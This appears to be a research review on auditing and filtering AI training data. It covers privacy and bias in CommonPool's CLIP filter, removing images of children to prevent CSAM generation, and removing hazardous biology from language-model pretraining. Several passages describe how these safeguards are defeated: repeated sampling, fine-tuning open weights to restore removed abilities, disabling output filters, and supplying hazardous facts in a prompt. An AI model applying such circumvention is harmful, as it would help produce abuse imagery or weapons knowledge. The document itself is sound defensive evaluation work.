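Random sampling works for problems as common as unblurred faces, but it can easily miss rare ones. A random 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would contain, on average, only about three of the 3,226 suspected CSAM images Thiel found. Even if an auditor checked all 12.8 million entries in the CommonPool sample without error and found no illegal images, the full dataset could still contain about 3,000. To find rare material, an auditor needs to search the whole dataset or, like Thiel, concentrate on the parts most likely to contain it.

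### "Publicly available" data and opting out

The audit team, which includes legal scholars, argues that data people can reach online is not necessarily "publicly available" in law, although web scraping is often defended on the grounds that the data was already public. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public data. It covers information about any identifiable person, and anyone who uses that information needs a legal basis. Privacy laws in California and Oregon exempt publicly available information, such as government records and widely distributed media. They also exempt what people have published about themselves, but only if the company using it has a reasonable basis to believe that they made it public.

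The researchers argue that an automated scraper cannot have such a basis because it has no information about who posted an item or for what audience. One image in the sample showed a military document with a social security number. An account in that person's name had posted it on social media, but CommonPool's copy came from a different site. Another website, the source of about 0.4% of CommonPool (some 50 million entries), now requires a login. The researchers could not tell whether it already did when the curators collected its images.

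This is a strong argument against exempting the whole dataset, but a weaker one against exempting many individual items. The authors accept that photographs from news sites may qualify for the exemption, and people often post résumés so that strangers will read them. Whether the laws apply also depends on who is using the data. California's law applies to businesses above a certain size, so it may not cover the academics who compiled CommonPool, but it would probably cover a large company that trained a model on it. The authors point to the fines that regulators imposed on Clearview AI for scraping photographs, but Clearview built a tool for identifying people, and a court might treat training a general image model differently.

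People who object to being in CommonPool can use a search and removal tool on Hugging Face, the platform that hosts the dataset, but they must know that CommonPool exists, suspect that they are in it and find the right entries. Duplicates make removal harder, since 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Hugging Face had recorded 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets by the time of the audit, and removing an entry does not affect the downloaded copies. A person who found their own medical photographs in LAION-5B faced a similar problem. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the pictures was responsible, because LAION did not host any images.

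Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which parts of a site to leave alone. CommonPool's download script ignores this file and follows only instructions attached to individual images, so an owner who wants to keep the script out has to mark every image separately.

### Which data the CLIP filter dropped

Developers usually filter CommonPool before training on it, often with CLIP, the OpenAI model that LAION also used to match captions to images. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this step in *Who's in and who's out?*, a year before the privacy audit. CLIP converts each image and its caption into lists of numbers called embeddings, and the filter scores the pair by the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A higher score means a closer match. The version that Hong and colleagues tested keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, those above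 0.243.

Gadre and colleagues favoured CLIP filtering because it produced better models. A model trained on their best selection, which relied partly on CLIP scores, was 6.9 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, than one trained on the unfiltered pool.

Hong and colleagues applied the filter to the 12.8-million-entry version of CommonPool and compared pass rates, the share of each group's entries that the filter kept. CommonPool has no demographic labels, so the researchers inferred groups from words in captions, the output of face-analysis software, languages and web addresses.

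English captions were 35.5% of the sample and passed the filter 48% of the time. Since the overall pass rate was 30%, captions in other languages passed only about 20% of the time, and English made up about 57% of what remained. This is probably because OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Websites with non-Western country domains also had lower pass rates. These gaps narrowed when Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, but some persisted.

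Among about 11,000 images showing a single face, the software classed 42% more as male than as female. After filtering, the difference was 64%. Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already less common. The pattern does not hold for every apparent racial group. About two-thirds of the faces were classed as White, but images classed as Black or Latino passed the filter more often than those classed as White. Only images classed as Asian passed less often.

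Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the filter less often than captions with other identity words. Captions containing "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also contained words for men, and those containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also contained words for women.

These comparisons show what the filter did to this dataset but do not prove that CLIP gave an image a low score because of the person in it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some groups' pictures may come from websites with more careful captions. The pictures may also differ in other ways. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial faces in which facial expression could affect CLIP's social judgements more than age did. Whatever the cause, a model trained on the filtered data learns from fewer examples of the groups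 with low pass rates.

The filter also kept material that a developer might want to exclude. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any category, 20 percentage points above the next, although their pictures often require a paid licence. Hong and colleagues also looked up the categories of 100,000 random websites, which supplied about 400,000 entries. On sites categorised as adult, violent or extremist, they found 211 sexually explicit captions that the curators' NSFW filter had missed. Eleven of these also passed the CLIP filter. Five of the 211 contained words referring to teenagers or schoolchildren, and the researchers chose not to look at the images.

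The researchers estimated that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions in the full dataset would survive both filters, and called this a 95% interval. The interval appears too narrow. Eleven cases in 400,000 entries correspond to about 350,000 in CommonPool, but a standard 95% interval for a count this small would run from about 180,000 to 630,000. The real uncertainty is even greater because the researchers sampled websites instead of individual entries, and one site may supply many similar captions.

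### Auditing a filter requires the data it discarded

Auditing a filter requires the data it removed as well as the data it kept, whereas the privacy audit needed only the contents of CommonPool. Someone who had only the filtered images would see 64% more male faces than female ones and could not tell whether the web or the filter was responsible. Much of the imbalance was already in the pool before filtering, and male faces passed the filter at about 1.15 times the rate of female ones. Hong and colleagues could calculate this because Gadre and colleagues had published the pool as it was before CLIP filtering. LAION published only the entries that passed its own CLIP filter, so nobody could do the same calculation for LAION-5B.

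CommonPool has a similar gap at an earlier stage. The NSFW filter removed about 3.2 billion pairs before the release. Hong and colleagues found explicit captions that the filter had missed, but its false positives are all among the pairs the curators discarded. Those false positives could be numerous or mainly affect certain groups. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that hate-speech classifiers are more likely to flag text by African Americans as offensive, but they did not audit the NSFW filter. An outsider could try to rebuild the missing data from Common Crawl, though many of the links would no longer work. This would be impossible with a company's private dataset.

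Developers can't keep everything they filter out, because they can't legally possess CSAM, and storing images of passports for auditors would prolong the privacy problem. But they could record the score and reason for each removal, and keep a random sample of the lawful material under restricted access. A small sample could reveal broad differences, since the comparison of male and female faces used only about 11,000 images, but studying smaller groups would require a larger one.

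### Why output tests would struggle with both problems

Entrants in the DataComp competition train CLIP models, which score how well images and text match. These models do not generate pictures, so no prompt could make one display a résumé. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when someone enters its original caption. But a tester would need to know the caption, and a model memorises only some of its training data, so personal data may be in the training set even if a test recovers none. Ordinary benchmarks would not show that the face blurring failed either. Gadre and colleagues found that models performed about equally well with and without blurred faces, so the 100 million or more images that SCRFD missed would hardly affect the scores.

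A developer who runs only standard, Western-oriented tests can miss a filter's unequal effects and conclude that it helped. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained on unfiltered English data with models trained on CLIP-filtered data, in five settings. The models trained on filtered data had error rates 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points lower on the average of several Western-oriented tests, but 2.1 to 6.1 points higher on GeoDE, a set of photographs of everyday objects from different parts of the world.

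*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. It measured how closely each model associated social groups, such as older and younger people, with pleasant or unpleasant words and images. A model's training dataset predicted these biases better than its design did, and models trained on data selected by neural networks tended to be more biased than models trained on data selected by simpler rules. This correlation fits the concern that Hong and colleagues raised, but it does not show that the missing images caused the bias.

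An output test can show that a model performs worse on pictures from some regions, if the test includes them, but not whether the cause is the web data, the filter or the training method. The most direct way to find out is to train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, which is possible only if the developer has kept the data the filter removed.

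## Removing images of children from training data: does it protect the model?

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, trained image generators with and without a filter that removes ordinary pictures of children from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend such filtering to stop models from producing CSAM, and large AI companies have pledged to act on the advice. The filter made images of children harder to generate, but a user needed at most about ten more attempts, and anyone who could modify the model could undo most of the effect.

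### Why removing illegal images may not be enough

An image model can draw things it never saw in training by combining concepts it learned from separate pictures. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, demonstrated this with harmless features. They trained models on photos of blonde people and photos of people in eyeglasses, but none that showed both, and the models could still generate blonde people wearing eyeglasses. This worked well only with enough training images. A model that has learned from legal pornography and family photos might combine those in the same way, even if its developer removed every illegal image.

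Models don't combine all concepts equally well. In experiments with simple coloured shapes, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that once performance on new combinations had levelled off, longer training did not improve it. A model's success at combining blonde hair with glasses is therefore weak evidence about whether it can combine any other pair of concepts.

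A developer can try to stop a model from combining two concepts by removing one of them from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier model whose developers filtered people out of the training data and then could not get it to draw any. That would prevent CSAM too, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people. Removing only sexual content or only children limits the model less. Creţu and colleagues tested removing images of children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit".

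### What the companies promised

Thorn advises developers to separate images of children from adult sexual material in their training datasets. In April 2024 it launched child-safety commitments with the organisation All Tech Is Human. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) lists eleven participating companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI.

The shared text commits companies to "addressing the risk" of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the training data for image, video and audio generators, but does not specify how. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* more specifically commits the company to separating the two. Even that commitment does not require removing depictions of children, because a company could remove the adult sexual content instead.

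Portnoff and Simpson's progress report relies on the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not audit. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, said it used detectors to separate sexual content from depictions of children. It said its detectors for sexual content were around 95% accurate and its age-estimation tools were generally less accurate. Mistral AI said it removed all nudity from its image data but would not disclose how well its classifiers worked. OpenAI said only that it took steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the first year, warns that removing CSAM "isn't enough" and that more companies need measures against combining sexual content with depictions of children.

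### How many children the detectors missed

Software has to find images of children before anyone can remove them. Creţu and colleagues counted any depiction of a person under 18 as an image of a child, including paintings and pictures that show only part of the body. They tested more than 20 detection methods on hand-labelled images, about 10,000 from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face. CC3M is a dataset of web images with carefully cleaned captions, and LAION-Face contains the images from LAION-400M in which software detected a human face.

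Some methods estimated ages from faces. Others searched captions for words such as "toddler", or asked an AI model whether the caption referred to a child or the picture showed one. The table gives the best result for each type of evidence in the main comparison.

| Evidence used | Recall, CC3M | False positive rate, CC3M | Recall, LAION-Face | False positive rate, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
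| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Captions helped because they sometimes mentioned a child that the image detector had missed, but they also caused many of the false positives. The method with 93.9% recall matched keywords inside longer words, so it flagged any caption with the word "celebration", which contains "brat". Another combination reached 92.3% recall on CC3M with a false positive rate of only 14.6%, so the last point or two of recall added many false positives.

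A filter with 94% recall would still leave many images of children in a large dataset. About 7% of the images in CC3M show a child. At that rate, a dataset of a billion images would contain 70 million images of children, and the filter would miss about 4.2 million of them. The chosen filter also deleted 27.2% of CC3M, and the researchers' estimates imply that about three-quarters of the deleted images did not show a child.

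Running the detectors on a dataset of this size is also slow. Creţu and colleagues calculate that labelling LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. A company can divide the work among many computers, but it has to pay for them. The researchers could not afford the best method for LAION-Face, so they used the CC3M filter on both datasets. On LAION-Face, it caught only 87.3% of the children.

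### Training the same model with and without the filter

For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on all the images and another on the filtered images, using the same design as the first versions of Stable Diffusion. They kept the training settings and data order the same so that any difference between the models would come from the filter. Following normal practice, they trained only the part that turns a text description into a picture, and used existing models to interpret the text and to compress and restore images.

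Testing for CSAM itself would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a child wearing glasses as a proxy. They filtered images of children out of the training data but kept images of glasses, which stood in for sexual content. They chose glasses because, like nudity, glasses can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child.

Human raters judged the results because age-estimation software makes too many mistakes to determine whether a picture shows a child. The main analysis included 1,135 adults recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each rater saw 12 images and rated their confidence that each one showed a child wearing glasses on a seven-point scale. At least three people rated every image. The researchers counted a rating as a success for the user if the rater was at least slightly confident. Raters sometimes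 disagreed, even about this harmless concept.

### Measuring difficulty by the number of attempts

A model that usually fails can still be easy to misuse, because a user can keep trying. Creţu and colleagues therefore measured difficulty by the number of images a user would have to generate before probably getting the one they wanted. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

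1 − (1 − r)^n.

The difficulty is the smallest number of attempts, n, for which the probability of at least one success reaches a chosen level, which the researchers set at 95%. If the probability of success on each attempt, r, is 0.2, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^13, or 94.5%, after 13 attempts and 95.6% after 14, so n is 14.

For small values of r, n is roughly 3 divided by r, so a filter has to make success extremely rare to be much of an obstacle. If only one image in 10,000 succeeded, n would be about 30,000, and a graphics processor can produce an image in seconds. The researchers point out that some offenders might wait even several days if they thought this was less risky than obtaining real CSAM.

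If the user can modify the model first, the total time is the time needed to modify it plus the number of attempts, n, times the time needed to generate and check one image. Creţu and colleagues suggest that developers of closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the company's servers, should try to make n very large. They suggest that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, should aim to make a successful modification take about as much effort as training a new model.

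### Results for closed and open models

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images used for training before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Images of children left after filtering (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Extra attempts after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
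| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model after fine-tuning | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The 12 and 9 attempts apply to someone who can only send requests, as with a closed-weight model. A more systematic search lowered them to 9 and 7. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026), a press release from Creţu's research centre, reports that filtering adds up to ten attempts. The unfiltered CC3M model must therefore have needed about two.

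These counts imply that about 23% of images succeeded when 12 attempts were needed, and at least 78% when two were needed. The filter thus eliminated roughly two-thirds of the successes on CC3M. That would be a large effect in an ordinary safety benchmark, but it delays a persistent user by only a few minutes.

The researchers take the lower count for LAION-Face as confirmation that filtering protects less when the dataset is larger. This is plausible, since more images of children remain after filtering, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size because the datasets also differ in other ways. The filter missed twice the share of children in LAION-Face, and every picture in that dataset shows a face.

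The protection almost disappeared when the model weights were open. After the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary images of children, which took less than an hour, a user needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model. The researchers also adapted models to depict particular children and found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered versions. This second result is weaker because it rests on ten images per child from each model and on five raters from within the project.

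A perfect filter might do better, but the researchers had no way to build one for children. They instead used Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data because it first appeared after the model was trained. The original model did not produce the character in about 100 attempts. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, according to one of the researchers.

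So complete removal seems to help against people who can only send requests, but not against people who can modify the model. Even the help against the first group is uncertain, because no successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a user would need about 100 attempts to be confident of succeeding at least once. A model trained without any images of children would also still learn from images of adults, who look much like children. The training data may have contained nothing that looked as much like Sprigatito.

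### The people in the images looked older

Among images that raters accepted as showing a child wearing glasses, the average apparent age rose from between 7 and 8 to about 15. The filter probably missed teenagers more often than small children, which would leave the model with mostly older examples. The researchers did not test this explanation. Fine-tuning reversed more than half of this increase on LAION-Face and about half on CC3M.

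The shift matters because the attempt counts treat all apparent ages under 18 alike. Sexual images of a 17-year-old and a 7-year-old are both illegal, but Creţu and colleagues cite research showing that offenders have age preferences, and some US states punish material involving younger children more severely. The filter was probably more effective for younger children than the figures of 12 and 9 attempts suggest. The researchers could measure this by counting an image as a success only if the child looks younger than a certain age, but they did not publish such a count.

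### Harmless concepts that disappeared with the children

Children often appear in photos with their parents, toys and playgrounds, so removing images of children also removes many images of these. The researchers used each model to generate 50 images for each of the words "mother", "woman" and "playground", and asked people to rate them.

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds. The filtered CC3M model was not significantly worse, probably because more than half of the images in CC3M contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained. The filtered CC3M model was better at drawing mothers, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures showed a child with the mother. But the mothers it drew looked about 12 years older after filtering, and those drawn by the LAION-Face model looked about 9 years older. The filtered LAION-Face model's pictures of women and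 mothers also looked more like paintings or dolls and less like photographs.

The researchers trained two more models using less aggressive filters, whose detectors had fewer false positives, but this did not solve the problem. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more artificial. On CC3M, however, the new filter made the model worse at drawing playgrounds, an effect that had not been significant with the original filter.

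A standard measure of image quality, which compares a large set of generated images with real ones, would have missed most of this. It showed no significant change in six of eight comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models. As with the CLIP filter that Hong and colleagues audited, a developer has to look at particular groups and subjects to see what a filter has done. Creţu and colleagues expect a larger dataset to restore the model's ability to draw playgrounds, because more pictures of them would remain after filtering. More data would not necessarily correct the ages of mothers in generated images, since the filter would still remove younger mothers disproportionately if they appear with children more often.

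### How far the results apply to commercial models

The experiments were small by commercial standards. LAION-Face supplied 34.3 million images, compared with billions for the largest models, and the tested models generated pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels. Creţu and colleagues chose the Stable Diffusion 1 design, which dates from 2022, because it is popular with offenders. They argue, but did not test, that newer designs and larger datasets would make filtering even less effective, since better models need fewer examples and combine concepts more easily.

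The choice of proxy could bias the results in the other direction. Glasses are a small, common object that looks much the same on everyone, whereas sexual content involves bodies and poses that the experiments did not cover. That combination might be harder for a model to generate. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child wearing glasses and that they can't legally check how well the proxy predicts it. They also note that a more complex proxy would need a larger training set, because otherwise even the unfiltered model might fail.

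The proxy experiment also doesn't prove that the models combined two concepts they had seen only separately. The filter left 9,800 images of children in CC3M and 519,000 in LAION-Face. Some of those children were probably wearing glasses, so the models may have learned the combination directly. Kale and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by excluding every photo with both features, but they used features of adults that are easier to combine. An experiment that removed all images of children wearing glasses but kept some other images of children would more closely resemble training on a dataset from which a developer had removed known CSAM.

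These limits make the exact numbers a poor guide to any commercial product. The conclusion about open weights is more secure, because fine-tuning worked even for a character that the original model could not draw at all. For closed models, no one yet knows how complete a filter would have to be. Kale and colleagues list this among their open problems and ask whether removing 99.9% of the relevant images would be enough.

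### The case for filtering as one layer

Supporters of filtering mostly present it as one safeguard among several. Thorn's checklist also calls for matching files against known CSAM, testing models before release and adding technical barriers to harmful output. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone and say researchers still need to measure how it works with other defences.

Combining training data filtering with an output filter could matter for a closed model. If the output filter blocked 90% of successful images, then at the CC3M success rates of roughly 78% and 23%, a user would need about 37 attempts with the unfiltered model and 129 with the filtered one for a 95% chance of getting at least one image through. Each blocked attempt would also give the company a chance to notice the user and close the account. But this assumes that the output filter works equally well on both models.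 Filtered models draw older-looking children, who might be harder for a classifier to distinguish from adults. Users can also spread their attempts over several accounts.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) defends data filtering for open models too. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off a separate output filter by editing a line of code. If the model never learned from sexual images, the user has to fine-tune it before it can produce them, which takes more time and skill. Kamachee and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can always restore the ability, but argue that the extra effort still deters some people, especially since many who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare this to online piracy, where removing links to illegal copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14% in one study, even though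 determined users could still find the copies.

Their main evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 but not version 1. On Civitai, a platform where people share models and images, searches for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2. Users had also uploaded 37,075 modified models based on version 1 that were tagged as sexual, compared with 186 based on version 2.

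Much of that difference arose because people used version 2 less for everything. Version 1 had 49 modified models tagged as sexual for every 100 that were not, while version 2 had 20, a reduction of about 60%, which is far smaller than the raw counts suggest. But some users said they abandoned version 2 because it could not produce sexual images, so the filter may have caused part of its unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design and in users' preferences may also have contributed. The comparison concerns the removal of sexual content, so it doesn't show that removing images of children would have a similar effect.

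Filtering does not always visibly affect how a model is used. Alibaba said it filtered inappropriate content from the training data for its open video model Wan 2.1, but Kamachee and colleagues found that the Wan 2 models were among the most popular for sexual videos. Alibaba gave no details of its filter, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter removed too little or users later restored the model's ability to make such videos.

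The disagreement is largely about which users to plan for. Creţu and colleagues assume a motivated offender who already breaks the law and may cooperate with others, and for whom an hour of fine-tuning is a minor inconvenience. Kamachee and colleagues consider a much larger population that includes curious teenagers. Their argument is persuasive if each user has to fine-tune the model alone, but one person can share a fine-tuned model with thousands of others or build it into an app that requires no skill. The protection then depends on whether platforms remove such models, a step Kamachee and colleagues also recommend.

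Filtering is easier to justify for a closed model, provided the company measures both its benefit and its side effects. The company could train small models with and without the filter, and publish the detector's recall, the number of attempts and the changes in harmless images. According to Koltermann, Creţu wants companies to test their safeguards against realistic adversaries and share the results, because many that publicly support the child-safety recommendations have not disclosed which measures they use or how well those measures work.

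## Removing hazardous biology from training text, and harm that inspection misses

Filtering has so far looked more effective for dangerous biology in text than for images of children. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew less about the subject, did about as well on other subjects, and withstood far more retraining than models given protection after training. But they could still use hazardous information in a user's prompt. A filter also removes only what someone has thought to look for, and other experiments show that training data can change a model in ways a reader of the data would probably miss.

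### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, used "proxy" knowledge instead of real weapons information. The proxy was specialised biology that is fairly harmless itself but close to dangerous subjects.

Their filter had up to two stages. The first was a simple text search for technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects, and 6,178 remained after a second check. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data without further review. In the second stage, a classifier called ModernBERT scored the remaining documents from 0 to 1, and the filter removed those above 0.0105, a very low threshold. Building and running both stages took less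 than 1% as much computation as training the model.

On a labelled test set, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. About 90% of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, and the rest were web pages that the list had already flagged. The recall figure therefore doesn't measure how many hazardous web pages the list misses.

### What the filtered models knew

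Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion tokens came from general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional material. The table compares the unfiltered model with the two filtered models that the researchers studied most closely.

| | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, with classifier added in the last phase |
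|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first phase | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, last phase | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The biology questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark with four options per question. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original benchmark, so O'Brien and colleagues made one version of the test without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the other version, the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

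The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing when they rated each answer separately, but well above it on multiple choice. Clues in the answer options may explain some of the multiple-choice score. A model trained entirely on data filtered with both stages scored 35.3% on multiple choice and 25.7% when rating answers separately, so keeping more of the harmless documents weakened protection only slightly.

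The higher general average in the last column comes mostly from one reading test, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the model filtered by keywords alone scored 43.2% and the unfiltered model scored 44.9%. MMLU includes some virology, so part of that small drop may be intended.

### Retraining, and answers supplied in the prompt

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their models on two passes through 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (updates of the weights). Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles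 quickly disabled it, but the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant for up to 10,000 training steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as the most training anyone would need to restore the lost knowledge. They estimate that the run takes about ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not much computation and expect the data to be the harder part. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. That would deter many individuals, but, as with image models, one group could do the work and share the result.

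The filter gave no protection when the prompt contained the information. The researchers had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the tested models each question with its abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Models learn from all kinds of text how to find an answer in a passage, so filtering out biology papers removes facts but not this skill. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool directly, which limits how much the model helps.

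Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. For closed models, the ability to use supplied text could be an advantage, because a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted scientists the same model with access to a restricted database.

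### Anthropic's experiment and later work

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ranked them by F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, came first with 0.96. A much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94.

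Running Claude on all the training data would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small classifier and tried adding Claude as a second check. Models trained on the resulting data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data. Claude had ranked first by F1 score, so an auditor who saw only those scores would have chosen the wrong filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which AI models had written, differed too much from real training data.

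With the small classifier alone, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. By the same calculation, the two filtered models in the table lost 42% and 50% of their advantage on multiple-choice questions, though the comparison is rough because the models and questions differ. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless subjects at that threshold. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, and they did not disclose the size of the models or the share of documents removed.

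Other companies have revealed even less. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told the magazine that large developers could certainly filter their data this way but are "incredibly secretive" about whether they do.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering suppresses knowledge more strongly in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This keeps the rest of a useful document and removes short passages from otherwise unrelated ones. Models can learn from such passages, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from phrases quoted on English web pages.

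Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text after token filtering only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both effects grew with model size. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. These are small models, and Rathi and Radford warn that much larger ones might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

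### Why the results look better than for images of children

Creţu and colleagues concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed image models and none to open ones. Their experiments differed from O'Brien's in several ways that could explain why the results differ.

| | Hazardous biology in text | Images of children |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the filter | 98%, mostly on scientific papers | 94% on CC3M, 87% on LAION-Face |
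| Share of data removed | 8–9% of documents with the keyword list | 27% of CC3M |
| Material used to retrain the model | 305 million tokens from specialised papers | Ordinary photos of children |
| Time spent retraining | About ten hours on one processor | Less than an hour |
| Measure of protection | Average score on exam questions | Attempts needed for one success |

One possible explanation is that a model can't work out specialised facts from the rest of its training data, but can combine familiar visual concepts. O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge, which comes from a few documents, and tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise information. They retested models that another group had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models.

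Maiwald and colleagues provide some support from another field. They trained models on protein sequences after removing the proteins of certain viruses from the data. When they removed only some families of viruses, the models did worse mainly on those families, so training on the remaining families did little to make up for the missing data. The Pokémon character in Creţu's study, which the original image model could not draw, is consistent with this result. The important difference, in both text and images, may therefore be between specific information and concepts that a model can assemble from others.

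How much the filter misses probably matters too. With a threshold of 0.5, O'Brien's two-stage filter would have removed 0.94% of the documents in the first phase. If that is roughly the true share of hazardous documents, and the keyword list caught 98% of them, the ones it missed made up about 0.02% of the original data. The images of children that Creţu's filter missed made up about 0.4% of CC3M and 1.5% of LAION-Face. When Rathi and Radford switched some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. But a better filter would not by itself protect an open image model, since Creţu's team used fine-tuning to teach theirs to draw the Pokémon character.

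For open models, the data needed for retraining seems to be a bigger obstacle than the computation, which is cheap for both image models and text-like models. Photos of children are easy to find, but selecting papers on dangerous biology takes expertise. This protection for text-like models largely disappears when the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest protein model's lost performance for less than $80, using sequences from public databases. The evidence conflicts on whether larger models are harder to retrain. The share of the original training needed to recover rose with size in the protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's language models.

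Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured protection. Creţu's filter eliminated about two-thirds of the successes on CC3M, a larger proportional drop than O'Brien's filter achieved on multiple choice, and it looks weak only because Creţu's team counted repeated attempts. Repeated attempts are less useful for facts, because someone who doesn't know the answer to a technical question can't easily tell which of ten different answers is right, whereas they can see at once whether a picture shows what they wanted.

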